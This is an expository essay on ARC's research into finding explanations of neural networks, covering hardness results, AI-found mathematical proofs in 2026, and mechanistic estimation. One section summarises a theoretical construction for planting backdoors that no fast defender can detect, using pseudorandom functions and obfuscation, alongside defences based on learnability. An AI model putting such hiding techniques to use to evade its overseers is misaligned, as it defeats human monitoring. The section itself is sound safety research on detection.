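The argument turns a formula F into a second formula, G, which essentially states that F has a short resolution proof of contradiction. If some setting of the variables satisfies F, then G is false, and we can give a short proof of this by checking the supposed contradiction proof line by line. The setting satisfies every clause of F, so it satisfies every clause derived from them, but it can't satisfy the empty clause at the end. If no setting satisfies F, any resolution proof that G is false is enormously long, if one exists at all. An algorithm that reliably found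 short proofs could therefore tell whether F can be satisfied, which is NP-hard.

The short proof against G encodes a solution of F. Someone who built F around a solution can write the proof immediately, but anyone else has to solve F first. So the theorem rules out a general method for finding short proofs, but leaves open whether the person who produced a surprising formula could explain it efficiently.

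### A string with a secret seed

Cryptography poses the clearest threat to the findability claim. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a generator turns 128 bits into 256. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length are outputs, so the chance that a random string is an output is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as the chance of 128 heads in a row. If someone's string is an output, and they didn't have time to search through anything like 2¹²⁸ strings, luck can't explain why. The explanation is the seed, which is half as long as the string, and anyone can check it by running the generator once.

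Making the string also takes one run. But cryptographers believe that for a good generator, recovering the seed takes about 2¹²⁸ trials, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers that each tested a billion seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to run that many trials. The existence claim is true of this string, but someone who has only the string can't feasibly find the explanation.

This isn't clearly a counterexample to Christiano's bet. The findability claim compares how hard it is to find the explanation with how hard it is to find the phenomenon, and a stranger hasn't found either. The string looks random, so the stranger sees nothing to explain until somebody says that it came from the generator.

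ARC's standard for estimates also doesn't require the stranger to find the seed. We can build a circuit that takes a seed and outputs 1 if the generator turns that seed into the given string, and 0 otherwise. The circuit's average output is almost certainly 0 if the string is random, and about 2⁻¹²⁸ if it came from a seed. An estimate of 0 is therefore wrong by at most about 2⁻¹²⁸. Sampling is typically less accurate than that until it has tried about 2¹²⁸ inputs, so the stranger can match sampling by answering 0.

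Scrambled circuits are a harder case because an outsider can see the regularity but not the reason for it. The remaining reply is that whoever scrambled the circuit knew the explanation, which is why ARC wants to learn explanations during training.

ARC states this hope precisely in what it calls the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into a network's parameters θ. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that receives the same seed and produces the explanation π in a similar time:

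T(s) = θ, E(s) = π, with Time(E) at most a constant times Time(T)

Here s stands for every random choice in training, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. Given θ and π, an estimator should do at least as well as sampling, on average over seeds and over questions about the network. If E uses as much compute as T, the total compute for training doubles, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. The generator is easy to explain on these terms, because T picks a seed and prints the string, and E can print that seed as the explanation.

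But this version guarantees only that E exists. For example, a "training algorithm" T might ignore its random input and print one fixed string, which somebody generated years ago from a seed they have since lost. The matching E is a short, fast program that prints the seed, but nobody can write it. The principle therefore helps only if people can work out E from T. That may be more realistic for gradient descent, a single known procedure used for many different networks, than for an arbitrary T.

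ARC's reliance on the training record also has a drawback, which is that the explanation may contain claims that nobody can check afterwards. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The training record shows E that this happened, but no structure in the finished network accounts for it. E can only output the claim that the network is a lucky one, and the estimator has to accept that claim without checking it. ARC accepts this because the guarantee would already include accuracy on average over training runs. If the estimator also had to verify the explanation, ARC would multiply its allowed running time by the number of parameters, which could be a trillion for a large network. ARC doesn't expect that much computation to be practical.

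The change affects the comparison with NP. A search by guessing and checking needs a verifier, as ARC's 2022 argument assumed. A procedure that builds the explanation while tracking the training may not need one. If it doesn't, the obstacle is designing the procedure rather than the hardness of NP search.

### Does gradient descent leave a key behind?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves several theorems that show how much a record of how a function was constructed can matter. The theorems concern a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function f that outputs 0 or 1. An input x\* is then drawn at random, and the attacker makes a second function, f\*, that gives a different output on x\* but agrees with f on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The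 defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it received.

A defender with unlimited time nearly always wins if the function takes k bits to describe and the attacker may change only a share of inputs far below 1/k. The description and some examples of the function's behaviour therefore contain all the information the defender needs.

The attacker can win if the defender's time is limited. The attacker chooses a secret key K for a *pseudorandom function*, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and scrambles the circuit that computes it to get f. To make f\*, the attacker removes from the key exactly the information that gives the answer on x\*, writes the wrong answer for x\* into the circuit, and scrambles the result. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, provided that two standard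 tools of cryptography exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a strong kind of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation.

The proof goes from one pair to the other in small steps. Using the reduced key with the right answer for x\* written in would leave every output of f unchanged, so good scrambling hides the substitution. To somebody who has only the reduced key, the right answer on x\* looks like a random bit, so changing it to the wrong one is also undetectable. But a defender who has K can compute the right answer on the given input and compare, which replaces an otherwise infeasible search with one evaluation.

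A record of gradient descent is easy to keep, but it may contain nothing like K. In the cryptographic construction, the attacker starts from something simple and then hides it, so the record contains the simple version. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and changes them to reduce the error on the latest batch of data, so the final mechanism may never appear in a simple form. The record shows where each change came from, but we would still have to work out what the changes do together.

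The paper also has a more encouraging result: if a fast algorithm can learn any function in a class from examples, then a fast defender exists for that class. The defender learns a copy of the given function from few enough examples that they probably don't include any changed input, then checks whether the copy agrees with the given function on the suspect input. It repeats this and takes a majority vote. Scrambling the circuit doesn't stop this defender, because the method ignores how the circuit works.

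This separates the attacker's functions from anything a fast learner could have found from examples. A fast algorithm that could learn a pseudorandom function from its outputs could also predict those outputs, so the function wouldn't be pseudorandom. The hard functions in the theorem exist because somebody already had a key. This doesn't mean that all trained networks are easy to defend, since nobody has shown that the functions gradient descent produces form a learnable class of this kind. Catching one wrong answer is also much less than explaining a network, because a defender can do it by relearning the function and taking a vote, without finding out why the function behaves as it does.

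The paper has one example of a defender who uses the mechanism instead. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more bits deep, because each such leaf receives at most 2⁻³⁰ of all inputs. Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs. The trees f and f\* disagree on x\*, so they also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. To keep this group within the attacker's limit, the two paths must read at least 60 bits between them. The path in f almost certainly reads fewer than 30, so the path in f\* must read more than 30. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the bits it reads.

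### Telling two mechanisms apart

In 2022 ARC hoped to use explanations to determine why a network had produced a particular output. For example, a network might predict a smiling face on camera because it predicts that a person will be there, or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. ARC used *tractability of discrimination* to mean that people can efficiently find an algorithm that distinguishes such cases, and *tractability of explanation* for the corresponding claim about explanations. If discrimination is intractable, even perfectly labelled examples wouldn't help, because no efficient algorithm could learn the distinction. ARC had no strong worst-case argument for either claim, and no convincing counterexample to either.

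The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its test case from number theory. Pierre de Fermat discovered that if n is prime and a isn't a multiple of n, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. This gives a quick test. For example, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes the test for every a that shares no factor with it, as *Primality Tests* explains. By Fermat's theorem, a² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, as does a¹⁰ when divided by 11 and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore by 561. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers, and there are infinitely many. So a number can pass Fermat's test through two different mechanisms, either because it is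 prime or because of a combination of divisibility facts like the one for 561.

A small change to the test separates them. Since 560 = 35 × 2⁴, one can compute 2³⁵ first and then square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by 561:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only positive numbers below it with this property would be 1 and 560 (which is equivalent to −1 modulo 561), so 561 isn't prime. The calculation also yields factors, because 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17. The Miller–Rabin test uses this reasoning. For any composite number, testing a randomly chosen base shows with good probability that the number is composite.

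Discrimination is therefore easy for primes once somebody knows a method. Christiano wanted to know whether an automatic method that had only Fermat's test and an explanation of it could find the stronger test, and he saw no obvious way to do it. Mathematicians had known Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries when, in the 1970s, they found a fast test that could tell primes from Carmichael numbers, though few people needed one before computers. A mechanical way to get from Fermat's test to the stronger one would have produced a significant discovery in number theory without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano called "a tall order".

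He thought a different test, based on the 2002 algorithm, might be easier to reach. It replaces the number a with an expression a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ are the same apart from multiples of n. For n = 3,

(a + X)³ = a³ + 3a²X + 3aX² + X³

and the two middle terms are multiples of 3, while a³ and a leave the same remainder. For n = 4 there is a middle term 6a²X², which isn't a multiple of 4. To keep the calculation short for large n, one sets some small power of X equal to 1. Christiano's hope was that one could describe the step from Fermat's test to this one as an instruction to randomise certain parts of the test, and that the instruction would take fewer parameters than the test itself.

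Such an instruction does work in some cases. The determinant of a 2-by-2 grid with rows (p, q) and (r, s) is ps − qr. It is zero for the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), because 12 − 12 = 0. It is also zero for (2, 0) and (4, 0), because the second column contains only zeros. The first result is a coincidence of the particular numbers, while the second follows from the positions of the zeros in the grid. We can tell them apart by replacing every non-zero entry with a new random number and recalculating. The first determinant will almost certainly change, and the second will stay at zero.

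A discriminator can also exist without being findable. Suppose someone scrambles a circuit that outputs 1 when either of two conditions holds. A short discriminator can unscramble the circuit and check which condition held, but someone who didn't scramble it may have no way to find that discriminator.

Christiano knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. This didn't reassure him much, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for other people to look for counterexamples. He guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering with sensors.

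### What "explanation" means in hardness results

Other researchers have proved that explaining machine-learning models is often intractable. Most of these theorems are not direct evidence against Christiano, because they concern a different kind of explanation.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied *circuit discovery*, the search for a part of a neural network (a circuit) that does some job by itself. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's answer is NP-hard even for a single input, and they proved that many looser versions of the task, including approximate ones, are hard too.

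Other researchers explain a single decision by pointing to features of the input. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies this and several other kinds of explanation for additive models, which people generally regard as easy to interpret. An additive model gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature, then adds up the scores. If it has to make a decision, it compares the total with a threshold.

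Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's total score is at least 0. Everyone starts from −1, and one applicant gets 5 points for income, 4 for savings and 2 for the age of the account, for a total of 10. The lowest possible scores are −3 for income, 1 for savings and −2 for account age. If the applicant's income stays the same and the other two features take their lowest scores, the total is still 5 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 3, so income alone is a sufficient reason for approval. This method is fast if we can find the lowest score for each feature, for instance by trying every value. If a neural network computes each score from a continuous quantity, finding the lowest one is itself a hard problem.

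| What counts as an explanation | Each feature has a few possible values | Neural networks score continuous features |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest set of features that guarantees the decision | fast | coNP-complete |
| The fewest features whose change could reverse the decision | fast | NP-complete |
| Whether it is true that a feature never affects the decision | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
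| Each feature's average contribution to a numerical output (its Shapley value) | fast | #P-complete |
| Each feature's average contribution to a yes-or-no decision | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem in NP, and likewise for coNP. #P is the corresponding class for counting how many solutions a problem has, which is probably harder still. Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding an explanation depends heavily on what one asks for. Adding a threshold to a model can make the same kind of explanation go from easy to intractable to find. Guy Amir, Bassan and Guy Katz had earlier shown that the difficulty also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. If it needs to hold only for realistic inputs, the difficulty depends on how complicated those inputs are to describe.

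ARC asks for estimates instead of proofs, but explanations that only have to be probably right can be harder to find than ones that guarantee the result. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees a decision tree's decision. It is easy to find one from which no feature can be removed, by starting with all the features and dropping them one by one for as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. But if the remaining features only have to make the decision likely, with a probability threshold that the user sets, no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP.

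A rule on three bits, equivalent to an example in their paper, shows how the step-by-step method can fail. The rule answers 1 unless exactly two of the bits are 1. On the input 1, 1, 1 it answers 1, and the user wants features that make this answer at least 62.5 per cent likely. Keeping all three bits makes it certain. Dropping any single bit lowers the probability to 50 per cent, so the method stops there. But dropping all three raises it to exactly 62.5 per cent, because five of the eight possible inputs give the answer 1. The best explanation is therefore the empty set, but removing bits one at a time reaches it only through sets that fall below the threshold.

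Arenas and colleagues nevertheless solved practical instances with SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. A hardness theorem implies that every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never arise in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that training even a three-neuron network is NP-complete in the worst case, yet people now train networks with millions of neurons.

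The theorems also get much of their force from words such as "smallest", "guarantees" and "never", none of which ARC needs. Suppose a network evaluates a logical formula of 100 variables and outputs 1 only if the formula is true and another input, z, is also 1. Proving that z *never* affects the output requires proving that the formula has no solution. If it has exactly one, z matters for one setting of the variables in 2¹⁰⁰, and an estimate of "practically never" is as good as any that feasible sampling could give. But ARC eventually wants to estimate the chance of catastrophes too rare to show up in samples. If a network did something terrible only on the solution to a puzzle like this, the hardness of the puzzle would again be an obstacle, unless the training record showed how the puzzle got into the network.

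## How people and machines find proofs in practice

In the worst case, searching for a proof is hopeless, yet mathematicians regularly find proofs that run to hundreds of pages. In 2022 Timothy Gowers based a research programme on this puzzle, under the title *How can it be feasible to find proofs?* He wanted to understand how people find proofs in enough detail to write a program that works the same way. Four years later, AI systems are proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, though these systems don't work the way he planned.

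### Why mathematicians succeed

Part of Gowers's answer is that mathematicians work on unusual statements. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022) describes a small region of the space of all statements and proofs, where each statement is interesting and its proof gives understanding. The hardness theorems concern arbitrary statements, including ones built around a secret, so they leave open whether proofs in this region are easy to find.

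Gowers also thinks that people can build such proofs from steps that are each suggested by what is already on the page. In the early 2010s he and Mohan Ganesalingam wrote a program that solved simple textbook problems in this way. One problem is to prove that the numbers common to two *open* sets, A and B, also form an open set. A set of numbers is open if for each x in the set there is a distance d > 0 such that all numbers closer to x than d are also in the set.

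A crude search would try one formula for d after another. The motivated approach leaves d blank at first. For any x in both A and B, we need a d such that every number y closer to x than d is also in both. The only available way to show that y is in A is to use the fact that A is open, which gives a distance a such that every number closer to x than a is in A. In the same way, B gives a distance b. So d must be no larger than either a or b, and the smaller of the two will do. This requires no guessing, and there are never more than a handful of sensible things to try. Having so few options greatly reduces the search in longer proofs. With 100 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to search, but with two options there are only about a million.

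Gowers (2023) points out that to choose what to work on, mathematicians have to judge which statements are likely to be true and which of those have easy proofs. He adds that trying to disprove a true statement is often a good way to find its proof, because the reason the attempts fail can suggest how to prove it.

This account risks being circular, since one could define the special statements as the ones whose proofs people manage to find. *Compression is all you need* (2026) offers an independent description. It models human mathematics as a hierarchy of definitions and tests the model on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. When every definition is expanded until only the most basic terms remain, the length of statements grows exponentially with the number of layers, while their length as written stays about the same. In a toy example with a chain of 40 definitions,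 each using the previous one twice, the last definition is as short as the others but expands to 2⁴⁰ basic symbols, or about a trillion.

The paper's thesis is that human mathematics stays where this kind of compression is possible, and that AI systems could use compression to decide which parts of mathematics are worth exploring. This makes Gowers's small region measurable, but it doesn't establish that compression makes proofs easy to find. The paper counts a short statement with an enormous proof as a sign of interest, and such a proof may be very hard to find.

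### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

In July 2026 a machine found a result about the Jacobian conjecture that looked like the opposite of a motivated step. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which it scales small volumes, with a minus sign if it also turns them into their mirror images. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

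Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that was, according to Human Progress, only 216 characters long. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it independently. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. The new coordinates are

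u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that checking the counterexample is extremely quick but the construction "appears like a massive miracle". The Jacobian determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, all but one of which must vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

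A simple symmetry explains some of the miracle. If we multiply x by a number t, divide y by t and divide z by t², then u is divided by t², v is divided by t, and w is multiplied by t. The determinant doesn't change under this rescaling, so it can contain only products that the rescaling leaves unchanged, such as xy and x²z. At most 36 coefficients then have to vanish, instead of 1,329, and maps of degree seven with this symmetry have 26 coefficients to adjust. This greatly shrinks the space that a search would have to cover, and it makes the coincidence much smaller but doesn't remove it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that account for which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but they left the coefficients of those products as an open problem.

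This is a small version of the situation in Christiano's bet. A machine found the phenomenon without an explanation, and people then found part of the reason with modest effort.

### Proofs from machines

Computers have helped with famous proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours. The ideas in that proof came from people, but in 2026 computers began to produce ideas for proofs too.

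On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A method from the 1990s divides the points of a network into two groups so that the number of lines running between the groups is always at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. The results also include a proof that L = BPL, which means that a computer with very little memory can solve no more problems by tossing coins than it can without them.

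Finding these results took little computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. OpenAI has also succeeded with a larger search, using 10,000 agents to study the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found a solution that becomes infinite in a finite time.

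The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided Claude repeatedly over several months. In *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says he began in a simpler mathematical setting and moved the search to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result was the 17-million-line Lean proof. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people, which grew to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

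Progress on the Riemann hypothesis had been fast and hard to predict. In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where Riemann expected all of them to be, up from 41.6 per cent. Anthropic wrote at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. By October, AI had shown that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, and the full proof came a month later.

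Several of the new theorems rule out any shortcut, a kind of result that seems to offer no starting point for a proof. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture about the permanent, a relative of the determinant that uses only plus signs. For the rows (p, q) and (r, s), it is ps + qr instead of ps − qr. The determinant of a large grid is easy to compute, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had regarded proving this as a warm-up for showing that P and NP differ.

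A day later OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), writes that he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. So fifty years without a proof is poor evidence that a statement of this kind has no proof, or that nobody could find one.

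The same result is also a reason to be wary of what experts expect. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2. Most people who worked on the Jacobian conjecture were trying to prove it. Both beliefs rested partly on nobody having found an obstacle, though neither was a heuristic argument in ARC's sense, with estimates that somebody could check and revise.

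### Counting the failures

A list of successes is weak evidence of how often search works, because researchers don't publish a paper on every problem a model fails to solve. A few groups, however, have reported how many problems they tried.

| System | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 67 problems with a best known solution | 23 slightly improved, 36 matched, 8 worse |
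| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 9 solved |
| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 proved |
| OpenAI's internal model (2026) | about 4,000 | 372 results, some of them partial |

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs by having a language model propose changes. A mathematician who tested it told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. In AlphaProof Nexus, summarised in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), a language model proposes strategies and Lean checks each step. The system solved 2.5 per cent of the Erdős problems and 9 per cent of the conjectures about sequences. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed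 model* (2026) puts the number of problems for OpenAI's model at about 4,000, which also gives a rate of 9 per cent. The rate of complete solutions is lower, because OpenAI counts "substantial progress" as a result.

Counting the failed attempts raises the computing time per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the average for a success, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. That is still very little for a problem that has occupied specialists for years. The real figure could be higher, since a model may well spend longest on the problems it can't solve.

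None of these percentages measures how often a true statement has a proof that a machine can find. The lists leave out almost everything that people proved easily, which pushes the rates down. They also leave out statements that nobody thought worth writing down, and we don't know how a machine would do on those. A failure may also be temporary. The problem of multiplying grids was half solved in October and completely solved in November.

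Mistakes are less of a worry when Lean checks the proof. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but so far none with one had. People make mistakes in proofs too. The same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

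### Knowing that and knowing why

Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years when OpenAI's proof appeared. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her first impressions. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to assemble the properties of one central component from claims scattered through the text. That component is a new kind of code, a way of writing information with redundancy so that a test can detect errors. She described it as "some crazy recursive construction", unlike the codes already in use. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code, and that people have a lot to learn from this one.

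Bad writing can make a good explanation hard to see. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes other mathematicians an account of which steps needed new ideas and which were already familiar. She thinks OpenAI's papers don't give one. The problem is partly in the presentation, and other people or models can fix it.

Some results produced by machines are easy to understand from the start. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, singles out a "simple, easy-to-describe" non-sofic group, an infinite system of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate. Mathematicians had long wondered whether any such group existed.

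A clearly written proof can still fail to explain why a theorem is true. In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on some property of the objects involved and shows how the conclusion would change if that property changed. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time proves that their sum is 5,050. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, which proves the same result and also shows how the sum would change if the list ended at 200 or contained only even numbers. By this test, the rescaling symmetry partly explains the Jacobian counterexample, while multiplying out the determinant only confirms it.

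Even when a computer-checked proof comes with a readable paper, the paper may give a different argument, so understanding the paper may not mean understanding the checked proof. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

Five days before OpenAI announced that result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well without a theorem, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop to solve it. The outcome has been better than he feared in at least one case, the November proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster for fluids with no outside force. Tao writes that the general strategy of this proof is broadly clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build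 an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

The explanation of the Riemann hypothesis came long before the proof. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime. The number of primes up to n would then differ from its expected value by something like √n, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the real primes stay about that close. This heuristic argument fits in two sentences, and it is part of why many mathematicians believed the hypothesis. The Lean proof makes the hypothesis certain, but so far it has added little to anyone's understanding of why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification of the proof by saying they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

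ARC doesn't need people to understand an explanation, so the complaint that nobody can read these proofs doesn't count against its plan. ARC would care whether a long proof removes the surprise or only divides it among millions of steps that each happen to work out. Nobody has tried to score the new proofs on this.

### From theorems to networks

In the talk *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers (2017) said that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. They did so on many famous problems in about nine years. Gowers had hoped to get there by working out why proofs can be found and writing the answer into a program. The systems that succeeded are instead trained networks, and people don't have a theory of why their search works. Without one, people can't use it to predict whether a similar search would work on neural networks.

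The successes support Christiano's 2022 argument that machines might find explanations by search once a computer can check them. Computers can already check proofs, and machine search for proofs is far more powerful than almost anyone expected. This weakens one reason to doubt the findability claim, which was that finding long chains of reasoning seemed beyond machines.

The three-hour figure leaves out the model's training and the centuries of mathematics the model learned from, so it is less encouraging than it looks. AlphaProof Nexus did best in areas where Lean's library was already deep. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. No comparable body of theory exists for what happens inside trained networks, so a search for explanations there would start with much less. The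 strange code in the Unique Games proof suggests that machines can also invent concepts when the existing ones aren't enough, which would reduce this disadvantage.

All these searches began from short statements that people had chosen, so they have the same limitation as the historical record. A full statement of a question about a large network has to include the network.

ARC also wants something different from a proof. Before November, someone estimating the number of primes below 10⁴⁰ would have used the same formula as today and got the same number. The proof turned a very good estimate into a guaranteed one. For neural networks, nobody has a good estimate yet, and in most cases ARC wouldn't need a guarantee.

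If a machine searched for heuristic arguments instead of proofs, it would have nothing like Lean to check them. A search that rewarded plausible arguments could produce many mistakes like the one about sums of two cubes. The record of retractions suggests that the checker matters a lot. A better search would not solve this problem, because ARC still has to define what the search should look for.

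## What has been explained so far in neural networks

ARC provisionally judges an explanation by the estimates it makes possible. An algorithm that uses a good explanation of a network should predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network with the same computing power. So far ARC can do this for some kinds of untrained network, and for trained networks with a few dozen parameters at most.

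### The matching sampling principle

Take a network M with parameters θ and two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a chess program, c might be a position and x the random choices during a game. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and that every setting of θ has an explanation π, no longer than some constant times the length of θ, that meet two conditions for every tolerance ε:

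- G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than the error of sampling:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. If ε = 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its typical error can be at most 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

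The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one number to estimate, π could simply contain it, but π is too short to list the answers for a vast number of contexts.

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, but a crude argument predicts 50 per cent. Across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, that gap is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that different gates reuse the same inputs, and π can record this. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 possible settings. Then π only has to list the ten bits, and G can check each setting. If G can check only 512 settings, it assigns the rest a 50 per cent chance of outputting 1, which is slightly more accurate than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general, though it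 expects them to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

This form of the principle guarantees only that π exists. The version that also limits the computation needed to find π lets the explaining algorithm follow the training. A random network is untrained, so π can be empty, and the question is whether G works without it.

### Estimates without any training to explain

ARC began with the geometric problem of estimating what share of all directions lies in k random half-spaces at once. Each half-space is defined by a random vector in n dimensions and contains every direction within 90 degrees of that vector. Each contains half of all directions, so assuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ. But if two vectors in a plane are 60 degrees apart, their half-spaces share a third of all directions, not a quarter, so the estimate has to account for how the vectors are arranged.

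ARC's method starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each half-space in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of some low degree. Finally, it calculates the last polynomial's average exactly. A higher degree takes more time but gives a more accurate answer, and the trade-off between time and accuracy is at least as good as that of sampling.

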